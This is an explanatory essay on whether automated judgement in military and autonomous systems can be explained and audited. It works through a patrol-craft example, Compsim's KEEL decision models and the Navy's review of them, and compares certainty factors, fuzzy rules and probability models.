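# Automating judgement in military and autonomous systems: can the decisions be explained and audited?

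## What a soft decision is, and what explaining or auditing one means

Armed forces, drone makers and ordinary companies use software to make, or help people make, decisions that call for judgement. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces computer systems that support military decisions back to the 1970s. The early ones ran on elaborate decision trees, while many newer ones learn patterns from data. Anyone who buys such software, or has to answer for it, needs to know whether anyone can explain its decisions and whether an outsider can check them afterwards. Both depend largely on the kind of decision.

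Suppose an uncrewed patrol craft is watching a harbour approach at night when its radar picks up a small contact six nautical miles off the route, with no identification signal. If the craft diverts, it leaves part of the approach unwatched for over an hour and burns fuel it may need later. If it holds its course, it may miss a smuggler, or a fishing boat adrift with a dead engine. A formula can give the time to intercept and the fuel the detour would use, but not how many unwatched minutes a look at an unknown boat is worth.

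Choosing a supplier takes judgement even when a firm can put scores in a spreadsheet. Say a manufacturer rates two bidders out of 100. Bidder A gets 90 for price and 50 for reliable delivery, and bidder B gets 60 and 85. If price has weight w, between 0 and 1, and delivery has the rest, A scores 90w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 40w and B scores 60w + 85(1 − w) = 85 − 25w. The scores are equal at w = 35/65, or about 0.54, with A winning above that and B below it. Nobody can dispute the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle the choice, because the finance director wants w at 0.7 and the factory manager wants it at 0.4, both for good reasons.

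### Hard and soft decisions

A hard decision has an agreed formula or procedure that gives the answer. A soft decision has none, so a person or program has to weigh conflicting or incomplete information and choose.

Some decisions have moved from soft to hard. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971) gives the example of reordering stock, which in most firms had once taken the skill of a well-paid middle manager. By 1971 a formula did better on average for standard items. In its textbook form, the best order size is Q = √(2DS/H), where D is yearly demand, S is the cost of placing an order and H is the cost of holding one unit for a year. A firm that sells 1,000 units a year and pays $20 per order and $4 a year to hold each unit should order 100 at a time. The formula works when the firm knows its demand, delivery times and costs fairly accurately, and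 everyone agrees that the aim is to keep costs down. The choice between bidders A and B doesn't meet the second condition, because there is no agreement about aims.

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) is the classic account of problems without such agreement. It separates "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. Solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves is tame, because both the task and whether the solver has finished are clear. Deciding where to put a freeway is wicked. The planner has no rule for when to stop, so he stops when time, money or patience runs out. People who want different things may judge his answer better or worse, but it is never true or false. An optimisation program doesn't remove the difficulty. As Rittel and Webber pointed out, somebody must first set the constraints and choose the measure of performance, and that is the wicked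 part. In the supplier case, it is the choice of w.

They were writing about public planning, and although a patrol craft's decisions also lack a clear standard to be judged against, some of their ten properties fit it badly. A freeway lasts for decades, while a craft that diverts for nothing can turn back within the hour. They also held that planners cannot learn by trial and error, but a navy that meets a thousand unidentified contacts can, at least to a degree. This matters because some ways of automating judgement depend on many similar past cases.

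Promoters of automation tend to overlook that the "best" answer to a soft decision depends on whose weights are used. A writer for AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics, claims that AI can let uncrewed vessels beyond their controllers' horizon make "optimal decisions" in uncertain conditions. Keeley is more careful in *Giving Devices the Ability to Exercise Reason*, where he uses Rittel's terms to introduce KEEL, a decision-modelling technology that his company Compsim licenses. He writes that a tame problem has a "correct" answer while a wicked one calls for a "best" answer. But Rittel and Webber allowed a single best answer only for tame problems.

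Most real decisions are part procedure and part judgement. Gorry and Scott Morton used the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of a decision: intelligence (noticing that something calls for a decision), design (working out the possible actions) and choice. They called a decision semi-structured if one or two of these phases lack a procedure. The patrol craft may well have rules for detecting a contact and a short list of permitted responses, with only the choice left open. Brutzman and McGhee (2019) drew a flowchart of the procedural part of a comparable mission, in which an uncrewed aircraft helps to find a sailor overboard. A task ends in success, failure or an exception, and one box, "Report issue, await instruction", marks where the procedure ends and somebody has to judge.

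In *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, Kaliardos and Hansman (1999) call a process structured if people can reduce it to explicit rules, such as IF–THEN statements or mathematical functions. A coin flip is structured because its rule is exact, even though its result is uncertain. They class a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples, as unstructured, along with intuition and judgement. So an organisation can fully automate a decision that no one has understood or reduced to explicit rules.

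### Three ways in which information falls short

An input can be missing, as when the contact sends no identification signal or a bidder leaves the question about subcontractors blank. Software can detect an empty field, and its designer can decide beforehand whether it should wait, ask, assume an average or assume the worst. In a note on human-machine decision-making that the UK government published in May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle describe a worse case, in which nobody knows that anything is missing, perhaps because an adversary has hidden it. They argue that people can sometimes guess what is missing and that this is harder for machines.

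An input can also be unreliable. A radar return may come from a wave, or a bidder may overstate its own delivery record. Walker and Smeddle describe adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by an attacker to make a model mistake, for example, a weapon for a harmless object. A check for blanks misses these problems because the field contains a normal-looking value. Designers have to compare independent sources or give each input a measure of how far to trust it, such as a certainty factor.

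The situation may also be one that nobody foresaw. Every reading can then be present and accurate, while the fact that matters has no field. The radar contact may be an upturned hull with people clinging to it, when the designers provided only for vessels under way. Or B's government may announce an export ban in the week of signing, when the spreadsheet has columns only for price and delivery. Rittel and Webber warned that however closely a case resembles earlier ones, it may have one further property that overrides all the rest. Kaliardos and Hansman make a similar argument from the engineering side. A structured process needs explicit inputs, which the designer must name in advance, so it depends on the designer's assumptions about the world it will run in. A program may detect that its readings are odd, but it cannot report that a fact is missing if it has no field for it. This is arguably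 the worst of the three cases for an auditor too, because the stored data will look complete and correct.

### Advising and acting

Decision-support software makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person, while an autonomous system acts itself. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, made much the same distinction on a 2023 expert panel, saying that a support system needs a human to turn its output into action (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*).

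Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish decision support systems from autonomous weapons. Decision support can describe a situation, predict how it will develop or recommend an action. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, though a supervisor may be able to override it. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can therefore lead straight to a strike, whereas the same error in a support system does harm only if a person acts on it. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, can turn that person into a passive approver. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that diplomats talked mainly about autonomous weapons for most of the past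 decade, and that reported uses of decision support in Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to it in 2025.

The same machine can also switch between decision support and autonomy. ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, from a US partnership for coastal technology, uses the term "attended" only for operation under continuous human supervision, which requires constant telemetry. Suppose the patrol craft proposes a diversion and waits for approval. As long as the radio link holds, this is decision support. If the link drops and the craft is set to proceed after two minutes without an answer, it becomes an autonomous system, even though its software hasn't changed.

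### Explanation and audit

An explanation is an account of why a system decided as it did, given to a particular person for a particular purpose. The operator of the patrol craft wants to know within seconds whether to trust a diversion. An engineer who has a week wants to know which weight to change, and the engineer's explanation would be useless to the operator. On the panel that Woodcock reports, Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies how people work with military machines, said that a user who cannot explain how the system arrived at its advice may follow it blindly, but one who gets too much information has no time to consider it. He suggested that a system could set out the pros and cons of each course of action so that the user can take a more critical view.

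A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the decision. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. The craft's display might read "no identification signal", which is true and sounds sensible, when the deciding factor was a setting, left over from an exercise, that raised the score of every contact to the north.

People cannot always explain their decisions either. Walker and Smeddle, in the UK government note, contrast human decisions, which people can explain, with machine decisions, which often nobody can. Keeley objects that people who make errors of judgement frequently cannot say why. He has a product to sell, but he seems right on this. A person can nearly always give a reason, though it may not be the one they acted on.

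An audit is a check, by someone other than the operator, of what the system decided, on what basis, and whether that was acceptable. It depends on a decision record, meaning data stored at the time that let someone else reconstruct the decision later. An auditor can check a hard decision by recomputing it. If the formula gives 100 units and the system ordered 1,000, something went wrong. A soft decision has no right answer to compare with, but the auditor can still establish that the inputs were genuine, that someone with authority had approved the weights and that the software applied them. To judge whether the result was acceptable, the auditor needs an outside standard, such as the law, standing orders or the firm's purchasing policy. Walker and Smeddle raise the possibility of judging human and machine decisions alike purely by their effect. That would be simpler, but an auditor would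 then have to approve a reckless diversion if it happened to catch a smuggler.

A decision can be explained when it is made and still be impossible to audit later. Suppose the patrol craft diverts, and a second boat slips into the harbour while it is away. The operator's screen had read, "Diverting: unidentified contact, closing on harbour at 12 knots." She understood this explanation and agreed with it, and it was the real reason for the diversion. But the craft kept no radar data and its maker has since replaced the software, so three weeks later an investigator has nothing to check the explanation against.

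Suppose instead that the craft had different equipment, which stored every reading, weight and software version with a time stamp. The investigator could run the decision again, get the same diversion and compare the weights with the navy's orders. But when the screen read "DIVERT 0.71" that night, the operator pressed "accept" without knowing the reason for the diversion.

### Why judgement is hard to write down

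Knowledge capture means putting what an expert knows into a form that software can run. Engineers who built expert systems, a popular type of AI program in the 1970s and 1980s, tried to do this by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into IF–THEN rules. Kaliardos and Hansman recall that these systems were supposed to surpass human abilities but fell short, and that by 1999 many people thought the systems were mainly useful for supporting human decisions.

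An imaginary interview illustrates the difficulty. An experienced watch officer tells an engineer that she went after a certain contact because it had no identification signal and was heading inshore at night. The engineer writes a rule based on her answer. A week later she ignores a contact that fits the rule exactly, because it "moved like a boat hauling nets". The engineer adds an exception and asks what hauling nets looks like on radar, but she can't describe it, even though she recognises it when she sees it.

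Gorry and Scott Morton described the difficulty in 1971. They wrote that analysts can take models for structured problems from the research literature, but that the relevant models for unstructured problems are usually the "as yet unverbalized models" that managers carry in their heads. They thought most large organisations already had enough technical skill but lacked people who could draw these models out and formalise them.

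Wood and colleagues describe a newer method, training on data, which reduces the need for the interview. But explanation becomes a problem again, because no person wrote the resulting rules. Walker and Smeddle observe in the UK government note that a neural network can be a "black box" even when simple code specifies the network and its training.

People who work on soft decisions have responded in five main ways. Some still write judgement down in explicit models that a person can read in full. Others fit a model to an expert's past choices to infer the weights she could not state, a method known as policy capturing. More recently, others have steered a language model's answers towards the values of a particular decision-maker. Those who doubt that explanations are worth the effort would rather test a system thoroughly and rely on measured performance. Others hold that certain judgements,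 above all about whom a weapon may strike, must stay with a person however well the software performs.

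## An explicit model built from arguments for and against: the KEEL system

Compsim, a company in Wisconsin, built Knowledge Enhanced Electronic Logic (KEEL) to make soft decisions with explicit models. Compsim's *KEEL® Technology in support of Mission Planning and Execution* (2016) makes an unusually strong claim, listing "100% explainable and auditable operational policies" among the selling points. Compsim uses "policy" to mean a decision model, the guidance a machine uses to weigh information.

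### From notecards to a weapon

KEEL grew out of the Issue-Based Information System, a method for organising arguments on paper. Horst Rittel, who with Webber had described wicked problems, devised it in the 1970s. A group writes down a question, or issue, then the possible answers, or positions, and then the arguments for and against each position. For the patrol craft, the issue might be what to do about the unidentified contact, with "divert" and "hold course" as positions. An argument can raise a new issue, so the notes grow into a tree.

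*Review of Knowledge Enhanced Electronic Logic (KEEL) Technology* (Mehmood and Sivapragasam, 2016), a report from a US Navy laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, describes how Rittel's method moved from notecards to software. Compsim, which started in 1999, brought the method to Windows computers as the Compsim Management Tool. It offered the tool for subjective business decisions, such as ranking projects or selecting a vendor, as in the choice between bidders A and B. The tool laid out the arguments for a person, who then made the decision.

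Tom and Helena Keeley of Compsim then realised that a machine could combine arguments as the tool did to make its own decisions. When they tried this on an autonomous weapon, they found that a tree was too simple. A manager can settle one issue and then turn to the next, but a robot has to pursue its mission, protect itself, watch its surroundings and divide limited resources all at once, and each task affects the others. Compsim therefore added "wires" to the model so that the result of one question could alter another.

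### How a KEEL model reaches a decision

The expert builds the model in a program that Compsim calls the KEEL Toolkit. The watch officer from the imaginary interview, for example, would place a tall bar on the screen for the position "divert", and below it a smaller bar for each argument, with a green marker if it supports diverting and a red one if it objects. Each argument has a value from 0 to 100, which she can change by dragging its bar. Keeley thinks judgement is more like comparing images than following rules, so he expects experts to do better with bars than with formulas. The bars may well help the officer, because she can adjust the model until it behaves as she would, even if she can't say why. But she still needs to name the arguments, and she can't add a bar for a boat hauling nets if she can't describe what one looks like on radar.

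The position has an importance, also at most 100. The program first accumulates the supporting arguments, up to the position's importance, and then reduces the total for the objections. A single objection of 100 blocks the position completely. The officer can also set a threshold, so that the craft diverts only if the result is above, say, 50.

Wires connect positions, so the result for one position can change the importance of another, act as an argument for or against it, or move its threshold. For example, as the tank empties, a position called "save fuel" might lower the importance of diverting. With enough wires, a model can handle the three types of decision that Compsim expects in a military plan: whether to act, which of several exclusive options to take, and how to divide resources.

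Wires can also form a loop, so that "divert" and "hold course" affect each other. A single pass through the calculation may then leave the results inconsistent with each other, so the program takes a snapshot of the inputs and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

When the officer is satisfied, the toolkit turns her diagram into ordinary code in C, Java, Python or one of several other languages. Mehmood and Sivapragasam explain that the generated program consists of a fixed routine and a set of tables. The routine takes about 381 lines in C and is meant to be the same in every model. The tables hold everything about patrol craft, contacts and fuel. Compsim has used the same routine to steer a land robot around obstacles, to identify types of anaemia from blood tests and to choose when to shoot at a moving target. An "accelerated" version adds a table that sets an efficient order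 for the calculation.

After a mission, an auditor can feed the recorded inputs back into the diagram and watch the bars rise and fall as they did at the time. Compsim describes this replay as a chance to "watch the system think".

### Working out the patrol craft's decision

Keeley describes in words how the program accumulates arguments, but gives no formula. The calculations below use a formula that fits his description, though Compsim's own may differ. If two supporting arguments have values a and b, each between 0 and 1, their combined support is a + b(1 − a). The second argument adds a fraction b of the gap between a and 1, so the total cannot exceed 1. An objection with value c then multiplies the total by 1 − c.

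An auditor who wants to recompute a decision needs the exact formula. Keeley's description would also fit a program that added up the supports, capped the total at 100 and subtracted the objections. With one support of 60 and one objection of 15, the stand-in gives 60 × 0.85 = 51, while subtraction gives 45. If the threshold is 50, the craft diverts under one formula but not the other.

Suppose the officer gives "no identification signal" a value of 60 and "closing on the harbour" 50. She gives her one objection, that the craft would leave the approach unwatched, a value of 25. The importance of diverting is 100. The combined support is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, or 80, and the objection reduces it to 80 × 0.75 = 60. This is above the threshold of 50, so the craft diverts.

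Now suppose rain hides the contact for so long that the radar can't work out its course. The software enters zero for the argument that the boat is closing on the harbour. The support is now 60 and the result is 60 × 0.75 = 45, so the craft holds its course. The model gives an unknown course the same value as one that clearly leads out to sea, although the missing argument would need a value of only about 17 to make the craft divert. An officer who knew that the boat's course was unknown might have diverted anyway, or at least asked for another look.

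KEEL gives the designer some ways to handle this. Keeley suggests using extra inputs to show how far to trust a source, and attaching a confidence factor to an observation so that a doubtful one counts for less. The officer could also add "course unknown" as a supporting argument, but she has to think of it beforehand. Mehmood and Sivapragasam point out that all the parts of a KEEL model work at the same time, so it can't contain a step-by-step check of its inputs. A programmer would have to write the check for a blank reading in the surrounding code. The choice to replace a blank with zero, which decided this case, might then not appear in the model that the officer and the navy's lawyers had approved. Some other explicit methods, such as certain forms of probability and formal argument, distinguish "unknown" from "no".

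A result of zero is ambiguous too. Keeley says that a position with no support scores the same as one that an objection has fully blocked. If the sea is empty, "divert" scores 0. If a contact gives "divert" a support of 80 but lies across a border that the craft must not cross, the objection is 100 and "divert" again scores 0. An investigator would want to know about the second case, because somebody may have been in trouble while a standing order kept the craft away. The bars in the diagram show the difference, but a log that stores only the final score doesn't.

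Wires make the result harder to attribute to any one argument. Suppose "save fuel" lowers diverting's importance to 60. The support then stops at 60 instead of reaching 80, and the objection reduces it to 45. The missing-course case had the same score for a different reason.

Circular wires let results affect each other. For example, "divert" might have a support of 80 and "hold course" 50, with each result acting as an objection to the other. On the first pass, "divert" gets 80 and "hold course" gets 50 × 0.2 = 10. On the next pass, "divert" falls to 80 × 0.9 = 72 and "hold course" rises to 50 × 0.28 = 14. The figures settle at about 67 and 17. An auditor can follow every step but can't give a simple cause for the 67, because each result helped to produce the other. The best way to find out what caused it is probably to change one input at a time and run the model again.

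### Keeley's case for writing policies down

Keeley makes the fullest argument for this kind of model in *Auditable Policies for Autonomous Systems (Decisional Forensics)*, a chapter in a 2015 NATO book for defence policymakers. He argues that a bad policy in a thousand mass-produced machines repeats the same mistake wherever the same situation comes up, whereas a sentry having a bad day makes only his own mistakes. Somebody has to be able to find and correct the fault quickly, and "you cannot fix what you cannot understand". He also wants to trace each policy to the people who wrote it, because a machine can't be held responsible.

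Commanders can tell a soldier to avoid "excessive" force and rely on training to supply the meaning, but Keeley insists that a machine needs numerical values for collateral damage and the importance of the mission. He notices that people are reluctant to provide them. This is understandable, but if a craft diverts for some contacts and not for others, its decisions already imply a weight for an unwatched hour. If that weight is written down as 25, an admiral or a lawyer can object to it before the craft leaves port. This is probably the best reason to use an explicit model, whether or not KEEL is a good one. Keeley recommends that military personnel develop and manage these policies themselves, since the military may tend to outsource all the software to the contractors who supply the hardware.

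His next argument is that a policy's meaning can change by accident each time one specialist hands it to another. In the conventional process, as he describes it, an expert explains in a document what the machine should do, a mathematician turns this into formulas and a software engineer turns the formulas into code. The expert may not see the policy working until it reaches a simulator, and if it behaves wrongly the whole process starts again. A lawyer who wants to check the finished policy has to read code or rely on a display that somebody has added. With a graphical language such as KEEL's, the expert builds and tests the policy herself, lawyers and safety staff review the same diagram, and software produces the code.

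Because the code comes from the diagram, the diagram can explain the code's decisions faithfully. If the leftover exercise setting that raised the score of every contact to the north was part of a KEEL model, an auditor could find it on the diagram as an argument or a wire. The diagram would not show a setting in the software that prepares the radar data, so the auditor would have to check that software.

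Keeley describes two levels of audit. In a high-level audit, a reviewer asks what information the system used. The toolkit can draw an influence diagram directly from the policy, with bubbles for the items of information and arrows for their effects. His example is a reviewer who asks why a system destroyed a building without seeing the children playing next to it. If the policy had no input for people near the target, the diagram makes this obvious. An explicit model has an advantage here because it gives the auditor a complete list of the items of information it uses, which a neural network working from camera images does not provide.

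In a detailed audit, a reviewer asks how the inputs produced the result. Keeley uses the example of a fuel gauge. Half a tank may matter very little when a craft is near its base, but a great deal if its engine is damaged or it has to make a detour. The value of fuel follows a curve, and other information can change the shape of that curve. The auditor has to check both that the gauge was right and that the curve was reasonable.

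Compsim's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues against machine learning by distinguishing developing expertise from delivering it. A machine that learns from data may act on lessons nobody has examined, and anyone who controls the data can influence the machine. The company concedes that human experts disagree about which factors matter and how much, but says that a person who puts a policy into a machine can be asked to answer for it. This is a good argument for knowing the weights, but it doesn't show that the expert's weights are better than those a program could learn from a thousand past contacts.

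Keeley's claims about speed need more caution. He says that reviewers should be able to go through an autonomous system's critical decisions in less than 30 minutes, whereas investigators may spend months on an airliner's flight recorders. But he cites Compsim's own page about auditing KEEL policies for the 30-minute figure. Even if reviewers can quickly find the relevant bar on a screen, they could still need months to find out whether the radar was faulty or somebody had fed the craft false information.

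Larger models are also harder to check. A person can read the patrol craft's model at a glance, but if a real one had 20 inputs, testing every combination at five levels per input would take 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, tests. At a million tests a second, that would take three years. The toolkit helps by showing only the parts of a model that affect a chosen position or are affected by it. But a reader who understands every wire may still not foresee what a hundred of them will do together. Keeley accepts that autonomous machines will probably meet tasks they haven't been tested on exactly, which is one reason he wants frequent audits.

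People may also not be allowed to see a model that they could understand. Keeley expects international humanitarian organisations to want to know how a system values human life, but thinks they probably won't get a detailed audit. He thinks the public would get one only through a formal review after something had gone very wrong.

### What the Navy tested at Dahlgren

In 2016 Mehmood and Sivapragasam looked for obstacles to using KEEL in US Navy applications. They focused on whether the Java code the toolkit generates behaves the same as its source diagram. They call their work the first independent review of the toolkit.

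Mehmood and Sivapragasam started with a thermostat. It had one input, the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and one output, which turned a furnace on or off. The thresholds were 67 and 70. The furnace was on at 0 degrees, stayed on until the temperature reached 70 and went off at 70.01. As the temperature fell, the furnace was still off at 68 and came on again at 66. They ran these steps in the toolkit and then in the Java program, and got the same results.

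In the thermostat example, the furnace at 68 degrees is on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down. An investigator replaying the decision from the 68-degree reading alone can't tell what the model should have done. Where a KEEL model depends on its own past in this way, the decision record has to include its previous state, or enough earlier readings to work it out. The review doesn't discuss this requirement.

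Mehmood and Sivapragasam then built a model that used every function in the toolkit but had no real task. They saved the inputs and outputs from the diagram, gave the same inputs to the Java code, and got the same outputs. They also read the code line by line and ran three programs that search for faults, and found no bugs.

The programs did flag the structure of the code. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent routes through a piece of software, which roughly indicates how much testing it needs. The main routine scored 92, whereas the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association recommends 15. Mehmood and Sivapragasam found no sign that this complexity had introduced a weakness. Compsim also has a reasonable defence, because if the routine never changes, somebody has to understand and test it only once.

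That defence fails if the routine changes. According to a footnote in the review, users can remove any code that a particular model doesn't need, which leaves a slightly different routine to check. The 381-line figure is also for C, while the tests covered only Java. Mehmood and Sivapragasam assumed that the toolkit was equally consistent in its other languages.

They didn't examine the toolkit's own code, which converts the diagram into tables. Keeley compares this kind of conversion to the work of a compiler, the program that turns a language such as C++ into machine instructions. Programmers trust compilers and very rarely check their output. The comparison is fair in principle, but people trust the major compilers because huge numbers of programmers have used them for decades and reported their faults, whereas KEEL had just had its first outside review.

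The review was also not entirely independent. It was part of a joint research agreement between the laboratory and Compsim, and Mehmood and Sivapragasam prepared it with Keeley's concurrence. They tested the more complex model with a program that Compsim had written, following the method the company had used to check its own Java output. They concluded that they had found no issues that would inhibit the use of KEEL in Navy applications. The tests would probably have revealed a serious mismatch, but the evidence is narrower than that conclusion might suggest. Mehmood and Sivapragasam were open about these limits. They advised Compsim to track versions of the toolkit, told new users to verify the code for their own designs, and called for a full safety analysis under a military standard wherever safety was at stake.

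The thermostat and the more complex model did not test the quality of KEEL's decisions. A thermostat has an agreed right answer, the more complex model had no task in which it could be right or wrong, and neither made a soft decision.

### Correct code and good judgement

Code may implement a model correctly even when the model is wrong. Suppose the officer's commander considers an unwatched approach more serious than she does, and gives the objection 40 instead of 25. The result is 80 × 0.6 = 48, and the craft holds its course. Both versions would pass tests like those at Dahlgren, and replay would reproduce both decisions exactly, but neither method can show whether the officer or the commander is right.

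The claim of "100% explainable and auditable" is therefore plausible for the calculation, if the auditor has the right version of the model, its inputs and any earlier state it depends on. It doesn't cover the rest of the decision. The diagram can show that the objection was 25, but not why the officer chose that number, whether the radar reading was correct or whether she had forgotten something important. The auditor must also be able to read the model. Mehmood and Sivapragasam say that the fixed code doesn't help anyone understand the problem as a whole, because the problem is in the tables. Seeing those tables as bars and wires requires Compsim's toolkit, and the company requires a licence even to evaluate it.

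Compsim repeated its claim four years after the Dahlgren review. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a draft with four principles for explainable AI. *Explainable AI*, a letter of comment by Compsim's chief executive, Helena Keeley (2020), rated KEEL against them. She gave it 100% for providing reasons and 100% for the accuracy of its explanations, because the diagram defines the policy that the machine carries out. On whether users could understand the explanations, she wrote only "easy". Showing that they can would require a test with users, since a lawyer may not find a diagram with 200 wires as easy as its designer does.

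The remaining principle is that a system should operate only in the conditions for which it was designed, or when it has enough confidence in its output. Helena Keeley answered that the designer controls this and that "KEEL doesn't care". This seems accurate as a description of the software, since the model will score an upturned hull as an ordinary boat unless somebody has built in a reason not to.

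No independent test of the quality of KEEL's decisions appears to be public. A navy could run one without much difficulty. It could have several experienced officers separately judge a few hundred recorded contacts that the model's author had never seen, then check whether the model agreed with the officers about as often as they agreed with each other.

It is also unclear how widely KEEL is used in 2026. Mehmood and Sivapragasam wrote ten years earlier that many industrial applications used it, but they named no customers. An undated entry in a trade directory, Military Aerospace's *Compsim*, calls the product "100% auditable", but the directory invites companies to add and update their own entries. An outside laboratory could probably build and test the basic method without waiting for Compsim, because the first three KEEL patents should have expired. The company applied for them in October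 2002, and US patents normally last 20 years from the application. One of them, number 7,009,610, covers the decision-making algorithm in detail.

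## Fuzzy logic, probabilities and formal argument: other explicit models and how they treat missing information

In the KEEL example, the patrol craft held its course because the software entered zero for a course that the radar couldn't work out. Other explicit models treat missing values differently, partly because their numbers represent different things.

### Certainty factors

MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. The doctors who supplied its rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so the researchers gave most rules a number called a certainty factor. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains that a factor runs from −1 to 1 and represents a change in belief. A factor of 0.5 means that the evidence makes the conclusion more believable, but not that it has a 50%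 chance of being true.

If two rules with positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, the program combines them as x + y − xy. This is the same formula that stood in for KEEL's accumulation of arguments. If one rule supports the conclusion and the other opposes it, the result is (x + y)/(1 − min(|x|, |y|)). MYCIN originally subtracted the opposing evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the system's developers, explains the change. Eight or nine supporting rules might together reach 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut the total to 0.199. Under the newer formula, the total stays above 0.99.

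The drop to 0.199 mattered because MYCIN treated a factor of 0.2 or less as "not known", which it kept distinct from "no". The University of Texas at Austin's *TMYCIN Expert System Tool*, a similar system, has one test that responds only to a negative value and another that can detect an "unknown" answer. The watch officer could therefore write one rule for a contact heading out to sea and another for a contact whose course nobody knows.

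As in KEEL, a total of 0 is ambiguous. It can mean that there is no evidence, or that the evidence cancels out, as when one rule counts 0.6 for a conclusion and another counts 0.6 against it. An investigator needs to know which rules fired, and MYCIN could help with this. Lecture slides from MIT show a session where a user asks why the program hadn't concluded that an organism was Neisseria. The program identifies the only rule that could have supported that conclusion and the clause that stopped the rule from applying.

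A reader who finds the right rule may still not know why it is there. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, argues that the program's rules condense models of disease that it doesn't contain. The certainty factors are also hard to interpret. MYCIN's developers admit that most of them mix probability with costs and benefits. They gave extra weight to the bacterium Pseudomonas in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. If the watch officer gave 0.7 to "closing on the harbour at night", a lawyer couldn't tell whether she thought such boats were usually smugglers or only that missing one would be serious.

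The main theoretical objection to certainty factors is that they count related evidence as if it were independent. Barclay Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), showed that much of MYCIN's method was equivalent to probability theory with independence assumed. Heckerman made the connection exact in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A ratio λ above 1 corresponds to a certainty factor of (λ − 1)/λ, so ratios of 4 and 3 become factors of 0.75 and 0.67. These combine to 0.92, the same as the factor for a ratio of 4 × 3 = 12. But multiplying the ratios is right only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false.

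Heckerman's example is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died at Chernobyl. If all the reports came from one source, they should count for little more than a single report, but certainty factors count each in full. The patrol craft could likewise treat a contact's size and course as independent evidence when heavy seas had distorted both radar readings.

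With more than two possible conclusions, the assumption is almost impossible to satisfy. Suppose the contact could be a smuggler, a trawler or a yacht. Even if size and course are independent for each type of boat, they won't be independent among boats that aren't smugglers, because a large radar return suggests a trawler, which makes a slow zigzag more likely.

MYCIN's developers replied that the program made good decisions anyway. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only one. This is good evidence that the exact numbers mattered little in that field. However, the developers suggest that the treatment stayed stable because one drug can cover many organisms. The result may not carry over to the patrol craft, which cannot both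 divert and hold its course.

### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy rules use words such as "near" and "fast", which have no sharp boundary. For each word, the designer draws a curve, called a membership function, that gives the degree from 0 to 1 to which the word fits a reading. Suppose "near" fits fully up to 4 nautical miles and not at all beyond 12, with a straight line between. A contact at 6 miles is then near to degree 0.75. This number measures how well the word fits, not the probability that the contact is near, since the craft may have measured the distance exactly. Similarly, if "fast" rises in a straight line from 0 at 6 knots to 1 at 16 knots, a boat doing 12 knots is fast to degree 0.6.

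The officer might write two rules. If the contact is near and fast, urgency is high, which she sets at 90. If it is not near, urgency is low, which she sets at 20. A common method uses the smaller degree for "and", so the high-urgency rule fires at 0.6. "Not near" is 1 − 0.75, so the low-urgency rule fires at 0.25. The program needs a single output, and one way to get it is a weighted average:

(0.6 × 90 + 0.25 × 20)/(0.6 + 0.25) ≈ 69.

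If the speed is missing and the software enters zero knots, the high-urgency rule doesn't fire and the output drops to 20. If the software assumes the worst and treats the boat as fully fast, the output is 72.5. Fuzzy logic itself doesn't settle which value to use, so the designer has to choose what a blank means, as with KEEL. The average also hides how weak the support was. The output of 20 comes from a rule that fired at only 0.25, but it would be the same if that rule had fired fully. An auditor who also has the firing strengths can see the difference, and can ask a sailor whether 6 miles is really "near".

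*ExpressIF®* describes a current system of this kind, which the French research institute CEA-List developed for decision support and automation. Experts write rules in near-ordinary language, and the system uses those rules to explain its conclusions. It can handle vague relations of place and time, such as one object being close to another or a vehicle parking for too long. Firefighters in south-western France used one module to forecast how a wildfire would spread and recommend actions, and another to monitor the temperatures of crews and vehicles. CEA-List claims that the modules improved the firefighters' response, but gives no measurements.

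The institute also claims that ExpressIF can work from incomplete observations. CEA, the public research body to which CEA-List belongs, says the certainty of the system's conclusions can vary with the quality of its inputs. This would be an advantage over the two-rule model, whose output has no measure of certainty. A buyer should ask for a demonstration with one input missing altogether, because an imprecise reading is easier to handle.

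### Probabilities and Bayesian networks

In a probability model, a missing input has a definite meaning. Suppose one in five unidentified contacts on this approach turns out to be a smuggler, so the prior probability is 0.2. The contact's radar return matches a type of boat that smugglers favour, and a match is four times as likely from a smuggler as from anyone else. The boat is also on an odd course. The officer estimates that 60% of smugglers and 20% of other boats steer an odd course, a likelihood ratio of 3.

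The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the two clues are independent, the odds after both are 0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3, and the probability is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. The certainty factor for the same evidence was 0.92, because it measured the change in belief and didn't account for smugglers being fairly rare.

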